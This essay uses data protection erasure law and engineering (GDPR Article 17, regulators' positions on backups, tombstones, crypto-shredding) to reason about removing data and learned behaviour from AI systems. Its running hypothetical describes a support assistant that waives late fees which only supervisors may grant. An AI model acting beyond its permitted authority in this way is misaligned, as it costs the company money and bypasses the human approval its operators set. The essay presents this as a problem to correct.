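# What data protection erasure practice teaches about removing behavior from AI systems

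## What does it mean to erase something, and where does an AI system keep it?

The right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, entitles a person in certain cases to have an organisation delete the information it holds about them. In the European Union, the right rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A 1995 directive had already provided for erasure on fewer grounds, and regulators and engineers have since had to work out what deletion means when the data are also in copies, archives, backups and statistics.

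People who build or run AI systems now face a similar problem when they want to remove a fact or habit that a system should never have picked up. The system's content is stored in several places at once, and some of them can't be read like a file.

A hypothetical home broadband company answers its customers through an AI support assistant, built by training a general language model further on several years of old support tickets. The assistant searches the company's internal documents before it replies and saves notes on the customer after each conversation. In the same week, a former customer asks the company to erase everything it holds about them, and an internal audit finds that the assistant has been waiving late fees, which only a supervisor may do. Nobody instructed it to do this. The most likely explanation is that it learned to do so from the old tickets. Human staff often waived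 a fee to end a dispute after a supervisor had agreed by phone, and the tickets show the waiver but not the phone call.

### What the law asks of the company

The customer's request depends on a few definitions in Article 4 of the GDPR. *Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, the "data subject". An account number or online identifier is enough to make someone identifiable, so a note reading "gets angry when engineers arrive late", filed under an account number, is personal data, just as the customer's name is. The *controller* is whoever decides why and how to process the data, here the broadband company. A firm that handles the data on the company's behalf, such as a cloud host, is a *processor*. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to narrow the definition of personal data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating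 stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing one. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and the existing wording remains law.

Article 4 of the GDPR does not define erasure. It uses the word only in a list of operations that count as processing, in the phrase "erasure or destruction", which suggests that the drafters saw the two as different. A workable definition is making personal data permanently unavailable to the organisation that held them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators coordinate their work, collected answers from 764 controllers through 32 authorities. Its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that some controllers seemed to think they had complied once a user could delete an account or an app, even though the account and perhaps other data stayed in their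 internal systems.

The right is not absolute. The company has to erase the data only if at least one of six grounds applies:

- it no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or used them;
- it relied on the customer's consent, the customer has withdrawn it, and no other legal basis remains;
- the customer objects to the processing and the company has no overriding legitimate reason to carry on, or the customer objects to direct marketing, in which case the company's reasons do not count;
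- it processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges it to erase them;
- it collected the data while offering an online service to a child, on the strength of consent.

For a customer who has left, the first ground probably covers most of what is in the tickets.

Article 17 also contains five exceptions. The company may keep processing data to the extent necessary for freedom of expression and information; for a legal obligation or a public task; for public health; for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it; or for bringing or defending legal claims. The words "to the extent" limit each exception to particular data and particular uses. If tax law requires the company to keep invoices for some years, it must still delete the chat transcripts. In a similar example from the UK regulator,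 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an employer can refuse a former employee's request for total erasure because it must still disclose salary details to the tax authority.

Article 17 requires the controller to erase data "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The one-month limit comes from Article 12, which gives the controller that long to tell the person what it has done, or why it will not act and where they can complain. The controller can take two more months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary. Regulators have developed their own practice on how the duty to erase applies to backups.

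A controller also has a duty to delete data when nobody asks. Under Article 5, it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, and it must be able to demonstrate that it complies. This principle, called *storage limitation*, matters more than the attention given to individual requests suggests, because most controllers in the EDPB survey had received no erasure requests in the previous two years.

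The controller may also have shared the data with others. Under Article 19, a controller that erases data must tell every recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and it must identify those recipients if the person asks. If the controller has made the data public, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. Both duties are only to inform, so the broadband company need not check a partner's database, and what the partner then has to delete depends on the partner's own obligations.

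The UK and California have comparable rights. The UK version of Article 17 keeps the six grounds and adds a seventh, for data that a controller processed because of an allegation by a "malicious person", such as someone convicted of stalking the data subject. This ground applies if the controller investigated the allegation and decided to take no further action. In California, consumers can have a business delete the personal information it collected from them and pass the request to its service providers. The business has 45 days to respond, or 90 if it gives notice, according to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* page. As written, this right is narrower than the European one, which covers data *concerning* a person, whatever its source. Its exceptions are also looser, and include some internal uses that a consumer could reasonably expect. The marketing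 news site PPC Land reports that businesses must also notify third parties to whom they sold the information or with whom they shared it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as in Article 19.

### Where an AI system keeps things

A controller can only erase what it can find. Some organisations in the EDPB survey had trouble with this (one believed that emails fell outside the right to erasure by default), and the EDPB advises controllers to map their personal data and where they store it before any request arrives. Erasing something from an AI system requires the same kind of map, but it must include some unfamiliar storage locations.

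*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to remove content from AI systems, formalises the map by defining the state of a system at time $t$ as $S_t = (C_t, E_t, \sigma_t)$. $C_t$ is the set of components, $\sigma_t$ is what each component currently holds, and $E_t$ is a set of arrows between components. An arrow means that one component copies from another, derives something from it, synchronises with it or may influence its behaviour. A deletion can fail because clearing one component doesn't remove content that has already moved along an arrow to another. Seven places are enough to map the support assistant.

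**Training data** is the text from which a model learned, including the company's folder of old tickets. It is stored in ordinary files that staff can search and delete. But deleting them does not change the finished model, because it does not read them when it answers.

The base weights of a language model are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They contain no row for any one customer, but models can memorise particular training examples. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) cites research showing that repetition, model size and the course of training all affect how much they memorise. The same research covers associations between a person and an attribute, which a model can retain without memorising any sentence word for word. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether weights therefore contain personal data.

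A **fine-tune** is further training on a smaller dataset, here the tickets. It can change the base weights directly, or it can leave them unchanged and produce an adapter, a separate and much smaller set of numbers that the operator loads alongside the model. An operator can remove an adapter by unloading it, but changes made directly to the base weights aren't stored separately and can't be unloaded.

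The **retrieval store** is the searchable collection of company documents. Software cuts each document into passages and converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts the question too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the model. One complaint report can exist as a source file, a dozen passages, a dozen embeddings and their index entries, and perhaps also as an answer cached for reuse.

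**Agent memory.** Many assistants keep notes, summaries, profiles and logs between sessions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all offer to save past conversations, and ChatGPT and Copilot can also store a user's preferences, according to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026). In the example that opens *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a user named Alice mentions her door code to an agent. By the evening the code is also in a stored fact, a summary of the day and a profile entry, and possibly in the database's free pages, the search index and last night's backup. Deleting Alice's message removes none of these copies. The same paper tested such copying with a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing the memory. Of 35 planted secrets, the model copied 14 exactly into some derived memory and carried over the topic of 22. A larger model might copy more or less, but the mechanism does not depend on model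 size.

The **current context** is the text the model is working from: its instructions, the customer's messages, the retrieved passages and any notes the system has loaded. It has a fixed maximum size. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* gives the example of 400,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The context normally disappears when the session ends, except for any part written to a log or to memory. Retrieved documents and stored notes can affect the model's answer only if they are loaded into the context.

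**Outside sources.** The assistant can call the billing system, a web search and a delivery partner's database as tools. A tool can bring back data that the company has removed everywhere else, and earlier tool calls may have left files or emails behind. Xu and colleagues distinguish everything a request covers from the part the operator can change and inspect. They don't count an outside party's message confirming deletion as verified removal. A company that has complied with Article 19 is in a similar position, because it has told the recipient about the erasure but hasn't seen inside the recipient's systems.

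### A record, a piece of knowledge, a way of acting

Erasing something also requires knowing what to look for in each of these places. The simplest target is a record, such as a ticket, a note or a row in a table, because someone can identify it, delete it and check that it is gone.

A piece of knowledge is something the system can state or use, such as the fact that the former customer was going through a divorce. It may come from one record or twenty, or the model may infer it from records that never mention it. The test of erasure is whether anyone can still get the fact out. This is hard to establish, because a model that no longer reveals the fact when asked directly may still hold it. *Sleeping Secrets* calls information "hidden" when direct questions rarely recover it, and adds that this proves neither that the information was deleted nor that it is still stored intact.

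Conduct is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, and it can be completely independent of what a system knows. The support assistant might recite the company's policy perfectly, including the rule that only supervisors waive fees, and then waive the next fee a customer complains about. Tests of knowledge can therefore miss conduct, and tests of conduct can miss knowledge. Xu and colleagues note that WMDP, a set of exam-style questions used to check whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, measures answers to questions and not harmful action. They also describe ToolDelete, a method that retrains a model to lose its skill with a chosen tool. Its tests show that performance with the deleted tool falls, but they do not cover information that earlier tool calls left in outside files.

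Both of the company's problems could sit almost anywhere on the map:

| Place | The former customer's data | The fee-waiving habit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The customer's own tickets | Tickets in which staff waived a fee |
| Base weights | Anything about the customer in the original training text | A general readiness to give way to complaints |
| Fine-tune | Details memorised from the tickets | The learned pattern itself, most probably |
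| Retrieval store | A complaint report that names the customer | An outdated fee policy, or model replies that include waivers |
| Agent memory | Notes and a profile | A note such as "waived fee, customer happy" |
| Current context | Whatever the customer has just typed | A waiver earlier in the same conversation |
| Outside sources | Billing records, a partner's database | Past waivers in the billing system, which look like precedent |

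The two requests are similar. Both involve the same tickets. In either case, the company would not be satisfied with a filter that blocks the customer's name or the word "waived" while whatever produces the output stays in place. Either problem can also survive in one place after the company has cleaned another. If the company wipes the notes, the fine-tune remains, and if it replaces the fine-tune, an old waiver in the billing system may trigger the pattern again. Someone will also eventually ask the company how it knows that the removal worked. Erasure practice has dealt with difficulties like these for a long time, so it makes sense to build on it.

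Still, the resemblance could mislead, because the customer has a legal right over data about a person, and the fee habit is not information about anyone. The company would be applying Article 17's standards only by analogy. The customer's request also covers specific data, such as an account number and a set of tickets. The ICO limits the right to data that an organisation holds when the request arrives and excludes data that it may create later. With the fee habit, the company cares much less about the waivers already on file than about preventing the next one. There may be no single record whose deletion would prevent it, since hundreds of tickets may each have contributed a little. Most of those tickets describe staff who did nothing wrong, because a supervisor had agreed to the waiver.

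The company also doesn't want the assistant to lose all its knowledge of fee waivers. The assistant must still recognise a request for one, explain the policy and pass the customer to a supervisor. Correcting the habit therefore differs from erasing the customer's data, which leaves the company holding less. The assistant has to act differently in the same situation, and it is not obvious that deleting anything will achieve that.

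## What do regulators accept when backups cannot be edited?

Suppose the broadband company agrees to the former customer's request and deletes the tickets, the account and the assistant's notes from the systems its staff use every day. The same data are still in its backups, the copies it makes to rebuild those systems after a fault or an attack. Many backup systems pack everything into one compressed or locked copy, so the company can't remove one customer's data without unpacking the whole copy.

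Deleted data survive in backups for as long as the company keeps the copies that contain them. *Data deletion from backups* (2025), an overview by ODO 24, a Polish firm that sells data protection services, gives the example of a company that overwrites its daily copies after ten days and its monthly copies after a year. If that company deletes someone's data today, the data will be gone from the daily copies in under two weeks, but the latest monthly copy may hold them for almost another year. Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", and European regulators disagree about whether such a wait is acceptable.

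### The UK: data put "beyond use"

The ICO's approach dates from 2012, when the Data Protection Act 1998 was still in force. Some organisations told people that their data had been deleted when it had only been archived and could be restored. Osborne Clarke's *New ICO guidance on deleting personal data* describes the ICO's guidance as an attempt to counter this. The ICO distinguished data in a searchable archive, which organisations had to treat like live data, from remnants in a computer's recycle bin. According to Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012), the ICO reasoned that such inert data is less likely to harm anyone.

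For data that an organisation ought to delete but can't, the ICO offered a middle course, which was to put them "beyond use". Out-Law News' *Firms do not always need to delete personal data* quotes the four conditions. The organisation holding the data:

- is not able to use them, or will not attempt to use them, for a decision about any individual or in a way that affects that individual;
- gives no other organisation access to them;
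- protects them with appropriate technical and organisational security;
- commits to deleting them permanently if, or when, this becomes possible.

An organisation that met all four conditions could expect no action from the ICO for keeping the data too long. It also didn't have to include the data when the person asked for a copy of their information. But a court could still order it to produce the data, and the ICO gave this as a reason to work on technical solutions that would prevent further deletion problems. In one of the ICO's examples, which is close to a compressed backup, a court has ordered an organisation to delete one person's information, but the organisation can't do so without destroying other people's information in the same batch.

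Luke Scanlon, a technology lawyer at the firm that publishes Out-Law News, doubted that other regulators would agree with the ICO. An organisation could qualify by showing that it "will not attempt" to use the data, but the ICO had not explained how to show this.

Under the ICO's current guidance, an organisation that receives a valid erasure request must take steps to erase the data from its backups as well as its live systems. The data may stay in a backup until the organisation overwrites it, provided that it uses the backup for nothing else and replaces it on an established schedule. The organisation must also be "absolutely clear" with the person about what will happen to the backup copies. The ICO thinks that a backup kept on these terms may be unlikely to pose a significant risk, depending on the context.

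The ICO kept this wording after the Data (Use and Access) Act, which amended UK data protection law, became law in June 2025, but it may still revise it. According to a notice on the ICO's *A guide to individual rights*, the guide is under review because of the Act. The latest update listed there, from May 2023, only split the text into smaller guides. The same notice appears on the ICO's *The right to erasure and the right to restriction*, which covers processing for law enforcement. There the ICO expects organisations to have "adequate systems and storage media" for carrying out erasure requests, and to put data beyond use "at least" where deletion is not technically possible. On that wording, an organisation that can delete data can't choose to put it beyond use for convenience.

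### Poland, Denmark and France

UODO, the Polish data protection authority, is stricter. A data protection officer asked it about backups, noting that some published advice called for prompt deletion while other advice let data wait in a copy used only for emergency recovery. UODO answered in *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* ("Deleting data from backup copies of IT systems", 2025) that the controller must delete the data from backups too.

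UODO argues that the same rules govern a backup as any other copy, because Article 4 of the GDPR counts storage as processing. When a valid request ends the legal basis for holding data, the controller can keep them only under one of Article 17's exceptions, and none of these covers data that are hard to extract from a backup. Article 25 requires controllers to design data protection into their systems, so UODO concludes that they should use backup systems that allow deletion. If removing single records would damage the rest of the copy, the controller can restore the backup to the main database, delete the records there and make a new backup. UODO takes this method from a guide by Poland's digital ministry, which admits that it takes a lot of time, but UODO does not accept that as a reason to refuse a request.

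The article's weight is uncertain. The UODO (2025) bulletin containing it has a notice that not every article represents the authority's official position, although this one describes its conclusion as the supervisory authority's position. The ministry has also given different advice. According to ODO 24, its guide for financial technology firms lets personal data stay in a backup until the controller deletes the whole copy, as long as the copy is secure and has a defined lifetime.

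ODO 24 considers UODO's method close to impossible in practice. It also argues that any edit breaks the integrity of a backup, which Article 32 of the GDPR obliges the controller to protect. Many organisations now make backups that nobody can alter for a set period, so that an attacker who gets into the network can't destroy them. ODO 24 believes that the EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive in practice requires such copies from essential services, and it calls the conflict with UODO's position unsolvable. That is probably too strong, because the lock expires, and a controller that set a short one could delete after a short wait.

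Article 32 might also provide a legal answer to UODO. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen argues that because the law obliges controllers to keep data recoverable, Article 17's exception for legal obligations could apply where a controller can't technically remove one record from a backup. But Article 32 requires a controller to be able to recover its data in general, not to keep storing a particular former customer's file, and the exception covers only processing that is necessary. The argument justifies delaying erasure better than it justifies keeping the data indefinitely.

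The Danish authority, Datatilsynet, takes a position between those of the ICO and UODO. NJORD Law Firm's *Sletning af persondata* explains that a controller must delete single entries from a backup if its system can do so without risking corruption of the rest. Otherwise, the controller leaves the backup alone, records what it should have deleted and takes this into account if it restores the backup. NJORD's lawyers had given this advice for years before Datatilsynet confirmed it. They consider a few leftover records in a backup that will expire anyway less dangerous than a backup edited so often that it fails when the organisation needs it. ODO 24 adds that Datatilsynet wants the list of pending deletions to identify records without containing personal data itself.

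Datatilsynet also checks whether controllers do this. In *Spørgeskema om procedurer for sletning i forbindelse med behandling af personoplysninger*, a questionnaire for inspection visits, it asks how they prevent deleted data from returning when they reload an old backup, and how they preserve the integrity of the deletion logs they then have to run again.

The French authority, CNIL, has a reputation for being the most lenient, but the evidence is second-hand. *We All Know About GDPR's Right to Erasure*, by the American law firm Hall Booth Smith, reports that CNIL doesn't require organisations to delete backups to comply with the right. ODO 24 gives a fuller version, in which the controller must tell the person when the backups will expire and make sure a restore won't bring the data back, but it quotes no CNIL document. A reader of *Backup Administrators* (2018), a post on the blog of the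 backup vendor Quantum, asked whether CNIL or any other national authority had ever publicly excluded backups from the right to erasure, and got no reply there.

| Authority | When the data must leave the backup | What the controller must do until then |
|---|---|---|
| ICO (UK) | When the controller overwrites the backup on an established schedule | Use the backup for nothing else and tell the person about the wait |
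| UODO (Poland) | Without undue delay, if necessary by restoring, deleting and backing up again | UODO provides for no waiting period |
| Datatilsynet (Denmark) | When deletion is due, if the system can remove single records; otherwise when the backup expires | Keep a list of deletions and apply it after a restore |
| CNIL (France), as ODO 24 reports | When the backup expires | Tell the person the expiry date and keep the data from returning after a restore |

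### What controllers do in practice

The EDPB's 2025 coordinated action gives some idea of how organisations handle the problem. The 32 participating authorities agreed on a common questionnaire. Nine used it in formal investigations, and the other 23 began with fact-finding. The EDPB adopted its report on the action on 10 February 2026.

The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and the 764 that answered are not a representative sample. Each authority chose its own recipients. Some wrote only to public bodies, while the Danish authority picked online casinos. The survey was compulsory in some countries and optional in others, a few authorities accepted anonymous answers, and some left out or reworded questions. Four of the authorities that contacted the most controllers had response rates between 0.6% and 14%, and the EDPB lists fear of an investigation as a possible reason. Organisations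 with poor procedures were presumably less willing to describe them, so compliance may be worse than the answers suggest. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it "high".

Half of the authorities were concerned about backups, but that figure doesn't show how many controllers had a problem. Many controllers had no specific procedure for erasure requests that affect backups, and many excluded backups by default without giving a reason.

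The controllers that did delete data from backups used many methods. Some waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one, or wiped their backups at fixed intervals, such as every month. Some replaced the personal data with random characters, which does less damage to the backup's structure than removing a record. One had a tool that collects everything about a person from all the organisation's systems at the end of the retention period, moves it to a separate system that employees can't access, and erases it there a month later. Others processed every request by hand. Some controllers reported that they couldn't change part of a backup that they had to preserve whole, and some had difficulty deleting anything from older systems or large cloud services.

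The EDPB accepts that it may not always be advisable to modify a backup, since a controller needs intact copies to recover from an incident such as a ransomware attack. In that case, the controller should track erasure requests and reapply them, as far as possible, to any system it restores. In practice, this means keeping a deletion log. The EDPB also recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. This guidance is not binding, and it is noticeably less strict than UODO's article, published less than three months earlier, even though UODO took part in the action.

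The EDPB also acknowledges that it may need to explain what "without undue delay" means for backups. One authority had come across controllers that deleted data in stages over long periods, and it found it hard to tell whether they had met the requirement. The broadband company therefore has no official time limit for deleting data from its backups. A 30-day cycle looks easy to defend almost everywhere except Poland, but a monthly copy kept for a year looks much harder to defend.

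### Why a delay can be acceptable

Some regulators allow a delay when deletion is difficult, but they also expect the controller to hold the data in a way that leaves the person nearly as well off as if the data were gone.

Above all, nobody may look up customers in a backup, and it must not influence how the company treats anyone. A company can easily break these conditions by accident. If the broadband company's engineers load last month's backup to test new billing software, or to assemble a new set of tickets for training the assistant, they are using the former customer's data again. Restoring the backup after a crash also puts the data back in use unless the company repeats its deletions.

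Access to backups has to be restricted because a backup is a full copy of the company's records, as useful to a thief as the original. How much protection is enough depends on the data. NJORD's lawyers say that deletion in general should be more thorough when data are more valuable or sensitive, because someone may put more effort into recovering them. By the same reasoning, a hospital should have less freedom than a broadband company to keep old backups until they expire.

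The delay also needs an end date, since otherwise it is continued storage. The ICO's 2012 conditions were weak on this because they only required an organisation to promise that it would delete the data if deletion ever became possible. The established schedule in the current guidance is an improvement, but the ICO does not limit its length.

Finally, the person has to know about the wait, or they can't question it or complain. CNIL has enforced the duty to inform people even where the data were already gone. *Failure to respect the rights of individuals* (2026) describes the €300,000 fine CNIL imposed in July 2026 on EXTIA, an IT and engineering company, after an audit connected with the coordinated action. EXTIA had received 265 erasure requests in 2024. It left 12 unprocessed, never told 166 people what it had done about theirs, and told another 27 too late. EXTIA pointed out that many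 of the requests came from job candidates whose data its systems had deleted automatically, but CNIL decided that it still had to inform them. A controller that lets a backup expire without telling the person would have a similar problem.

A nightly copy of the support assistant's notes can meet these conditions as well as any other backup. The fine-tune that the company trained on old tickets can't meet them while it is in service, even if it sits on a secure server and the company plans to replace it, because the company uses it in every reply. If the company withdrew the fine-tune and kept a copy only in case the replacement failed, that copy would be much closer to a backup.

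### Does this excuse bad design?

If a controller may delay erasure whenever its backup system can't delete data, it has little reason to buy one that can. It may even benefit from a rigid system, because a more rigid system allows a longer delay. UODO's use of Article 25 addresses this by treating the choice of backup system as part of the controller's duty.

The more lenient regulators can reply that they excuse only a delay in deletion, and only when the system will eventually delete the data. The ICO told organisations in 2012 to stop deletion problems from recurring, and Datatilsynet lets a controller leave a backup untouched only if its system can't remove single records. This answer is reasonable in principle, but it depends on regulators checking, and the number of controllers that excluded backups by default suggests that many don't expect to be checked.

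Regulators have been less lenient when the system that couldn't delete data was not a backup. The Danish taxi company Taxa 4x35 removed customers' names from its ride records after two years but kept the records, with phone numbers, for another three. JD Supra reports that Datatilsynet said a company cannot set a deletion deadline three years too late because its database makes compliance difficult. In 2022, Datatilsynet also reported Danske Bank to the police and proposed a fine of DKK 10 million, about €1.3 million. According to *Danish SA fine proposed for Danske Bank*, the bank could not document whether more than 400 of its systems had rules for deleting and storing personal data, or whether it had deleted any manually.

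The best-known case of this kind involves Deutsche Wohnen, one of Germany's largest landlords. In October 2019 the Berlin data protection commissioner fined the company about €14.5 million for storing tenants' personal data, including salary and bank details, in an electronic archive that had no way to delete data the company no longer needed. The commissioner had already criticised the archive after an inspection in 2017. At a second inspection in March 2019, the company could show neither that it had cleaned up the data nor that it had legal grounds for keeping it. The archive had none of the features that make a backup acceptable to regulators, because it was a working store of documents and nothing in it was due to expire.

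The courts then spent years on a different question, whether an authority can fine a company directly without identifying a responsible individual. In February 2021 the Berlin Regional Court ended the proceedings because it thought German law required the commissioner to attribute the breach to a particular person in the company's management, and the commissioner had not done so. Prosecutors appealed, and the higher court in Berlin asked the EU Court of Justice for a ruling. On 5 December 2023, in case C-807/21, the Court held that an authority can impose such a fine, but only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The higher court sent the case back to the Regional Court in January 2024.

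Neither of these decisions upheld the fine or settled whether the archive was unlawful. The EU Court's ruling on fault still matters to anyone running a system that can't delete data. The Court held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the rules, whether or not it actually knew. Deutsche Wohnen had received the commissioner's criticism two years before the fine, so it would struggle to argue that it could not have known.

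## How do engineers make a deletion reach every copy?

Unlike Deutsche Wohnen's archive, almost every database has a delete command. The command often hides a record well before it removes the data from the disk, and it doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Engineers therefore treat deletion as a process that can take months and fail at several points.

### From the request to the last backup

Google Cloud, which rents storage and computing power to other companies, publishes a timeline, last updated in May 2024, for deleting its clients' data. If the broadband company keeps its systems there, the timeline roughly describes what happens after the former customer's request.

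Before anything reaches Google, the company has to check that the request really comes from the customer and identify their data. The billing system may use an account number, the ticket system an email address and the call logs a phone number, and two people in one household may share any of these. If the company misses an identifier, some of the customer's data will survive every later step, and if it matches records too loosely, it will delete someone else's data.

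When the company then deletes the data, Google aims to mark it for deletion within 24 hours. A recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, in which Google can still restore anything deleted by mistake. If the company closes a whole project (Google's term for a group of resources with its own number), Google sends a signal with that number to the products that hold the project's data, and they suspend the project. After the recovery period, Google sends a second signal to start the deletion and repeats it where necessary until the products have acknowledged it.

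Google generally takes about two months from the request to remove data from its active systems, which handle live traffic. Backups take longer, and Google commits to finishing the whole deletion within about six months (180 days).

Those figures cover only the data Google stores as the company's host. The company's own software may also keep a cache, which stores recent results to avoid computing them again. The customer's details can keep appearing from the cache until the entry expires or someone clears it. A search index stores the words of each ticket separately, so engineers need to delete them there too.

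### Why a deleted record stays on disk

Many large databases never change a file after writing it. To delete a record, they write a marker called a tombstone in a new file, and searches then skip the record. The record stays in the older file until compaction, a background job that merges files and leaves out records marked by tombstones. Some embedding indexes work in a similar way.

Tombstones also protect a deletion when a database keeps replicas, which are identical copies on several machines. *Tombstones*, a page in the documentation for the Apache Cassandra database, gives an example in which three machines hold the value A. One machine is offline when the delete command arrives, so only the other two remove A. When the third comes back, the repair process finds that the others lack A and copies it to them. The documentation calls this returned value a zombie. If the two machines had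 written tombstones, the repair process would have copied the tombstone to the third machine instead. Cassandra keeps tombstones for ten days by default. A machine that stays offline longer can still bring the data back, because the others may have discarded their tombstones by then.

A tombstone doesn't guarantee that the record will disappear soon. Sarkar, Papon and colleagues (2020), in *Lethe*, studied the log-structured merge tree, a storage design used by Google, Facebook, Amazon and many other companies. A database with this design collects new entries in memory and then writes them to disk in levels, each several times larger than the one above. When a level fills up, the database merges some or all of it into the next. A tombstone enters at the top and has to pass through every level, because an older version of the record may be in any of them. The record is certain to be gone only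 once the tombstone reaches the bottom.

New data push the tombstone down. In the more common version of the design, the longest wait is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{T^{L-1} \cdot P \cdot B}{I}$$

where $T$ is the size ratio between levels, $L$ is the number of levels, $P \cdot B$ is the number of entries that fit in memory, and $I$ is the rate at which new entries arrive. With the reference values in the paper (a ratio of 10, three levels, 2,048 entries in memory and 1,024 new entries a second), the formula gives 200 seconds. For a ticket database of the same shape that receives one new entry a minute, it gives about 142 days. If users mostly update existing records and rarely add new ones, there may be no upper limit at all.

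Operators can purge deleted records by compacting the whole database at once, and some commercial systems do so every 7, 30 or 60 days. Engineers who work on Alibaba's storage engine told Sarkar and colleagues that this quickly hurts performance. Sarkar and colleagues built an alternative, Lethe, which gives every file a time limit. The operator sets a total, and Lethe divides it among the levels so that each gets $T$ times as long as the one above. With a total of 30 days, three levels and $T = 10$, a tombstone could spend about six and a half hours in the top level, 2.7 days in the middle one and 27 days in the last. Once a file exceeds its limit, Lethe compacts it even if the level isn't full. In tests, Lethe wrote 4% to 25% more data to disk than existing engines, but it handled reads 1.17 to 1.4 times as fast because it had fewer dead records to skip.

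Slow deletion can also be a design choice. *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems* (2019) measured how long Redis, a database that works mainly in memory, took to remove records after their expiry time. With 128,000 records, of which about 25,000 had expired, it took nearly three hours. A modified version that checked every record with an expiry time finished in under a second, even with a million records. Deleted data also stayed in Redis's optional log of past operations until Redis rewrote the log.

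After compaction, the disk space counts as free, but the old bytes may remain until something overwrites them. This matters most when a disk leaves the building. The current US guideline on the subject is by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released it in September 2025 to replace a version from 2014. In the July 2025 draft, NIST describes three methods:

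- *Clear* overwrites all the storage a user can reach, which defeats simple recovery tools.
- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, but may leave the device usable.
- *Destroy* gives the same protection and ruins the device, for example by melting it.

NIST advises against overwriting a disk many times, an old habit that adds very little protection. It also warns that overwriting can miss data on flash drives, because the user's software can't address their spare cells. Cloud customers can't reach the physical disks, so NIST says that encrypting their data and destroying the key may be the only workable way to purge it. The final guideline refers readers to outside standards for most techniques, but NIST kept and expanded its own guidance on this method.

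### A restore with and without a deletion log

Backups add a further delay, and after a restore the company has to repeat its deletions from a deletion log, as the EDPB recommends.

Suppose the broadband company backs up its ticket database at 2 a.m. every night and keeps each backup for 35 days. At noon on day 1 it deletes the former customer's tickets. That morning's backup still contains them, and the 34 earlier backups may too. One of these backups expires each night, and the day 1 backup expires last, on day 36.

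On day 20 the database fails. After an ordinary crash, the company could restore the previous night's backup, which doesn't contain the tickets. But an attacker has been corrupting the data since the evening of day 1, so the newest clean backup is from that morning.

| Day | Without a deletion log | With a deletion log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company deletes the tickets | The company deletes the tickets and records the deletion |
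| 20 | It restores the backup from day 1, and the tickets are live again | It restores the same backup, repeats the logged deletions and only then reopens the system |
| 21 | The nightly backup copies the tickets again | The nightly backup doesn't contain the tickets |
| 36 | The backup from day 1 expires, but the live system and 16 newer backups contain the tickets | The backup from day 1 expires, and the last copy disappears |

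Without the log, the tickets stay until someone notices them. If that happens on day 50 and the company deletes them again at noon, the last copy will disappear on day 85.

The company has to store the log outside the database it protects. Otherwise, the restore will also return the log to its state on the morning of day 1, before the deletion. The company can drop the entry after day 36, unless someone has set an old backup aside, perhaps as evidence of the attack.

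The example also assumes that the tickets leave the live database immediately. If they remain behind a tombstone for ten days and the backup copies the database's raw files, every backup up to day 11 will contain them, and the last copy will disappear on day 46. So a company that promises customers a deletion date has to add the delay in the live system to the lifetime of its backups.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

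Crypto-shredding avoids most of this wait. The company encrypts each customer's data under a separate key before storing it. To erase one customer's data, the company destroys that customer's key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in locked backups and on tapes in a vault. *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) presented an early version that could remove a file from backup tapes without writing to them. Google Cloud uses the technique in Cloud Storage and notes that it can make data unrecoverable before the backup containing it expires.

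Within months, Tim May, a member of the Cypherpunks mailing list, objected that keys are data too, so the method only moves the problem from one set of data to another. Back (1996) quotes his message in *Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers*. Perlman, in *File System Design with Assured Delete*, also considers it difficult to keep a key safe for a time and then reliably destroy every copy. Perlman proposes handing the short-lived keys to an outside service, which the owner of the files needs to trust only minimally.

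May was right, but the move can still be worth making because keys are tiny and the company can manage them separately. If the broadband company keeps backups of its keys for only three days, the former customer's tickets become unreadable on day 4 instead of disappearing on day 36. But the short period is risky. If the attacker in the example had also corrupted the keys on day 1, the company would have had no clean copy of them by day 20 and would have lost every customer's data.

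Under NIST's draft, an owner who relies on this method must have encrypted all the data before first storing them and must be able to destroy all copies of the keys. NIST warns against the method when a backup or a third party also holds keys, unless the owner is confident about how those copies were stored and managed.

Encryption also makes data harder to use. In the 2019 tests of Redis, it cut the database's throughput to a third. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) criticises key destruction because fully encrypted records are almost impossible to search. A company can decrypt the tickets to build a search index, but the index is then a readable copy that remains after the key is destroyed. The same paper argues that encryption only pseudonymises data, so data protection law still applies to it. This argument is clearly right while the company has the key,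 but much weaker once the company has destroyed every copy of it. It regains some force if someone may one day break the encryption.

### Following the links between data

None of these techniques reaches a copy that nobody knows about. Engineers can keep a lineage graph, which records the data that went into each copy or dataset, and use it to follow a deletion from one item to the next. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes a related system at Facebook, now Meta. Its graph covers links between stored objects, such as an account and its photos, but not everything computed from them.

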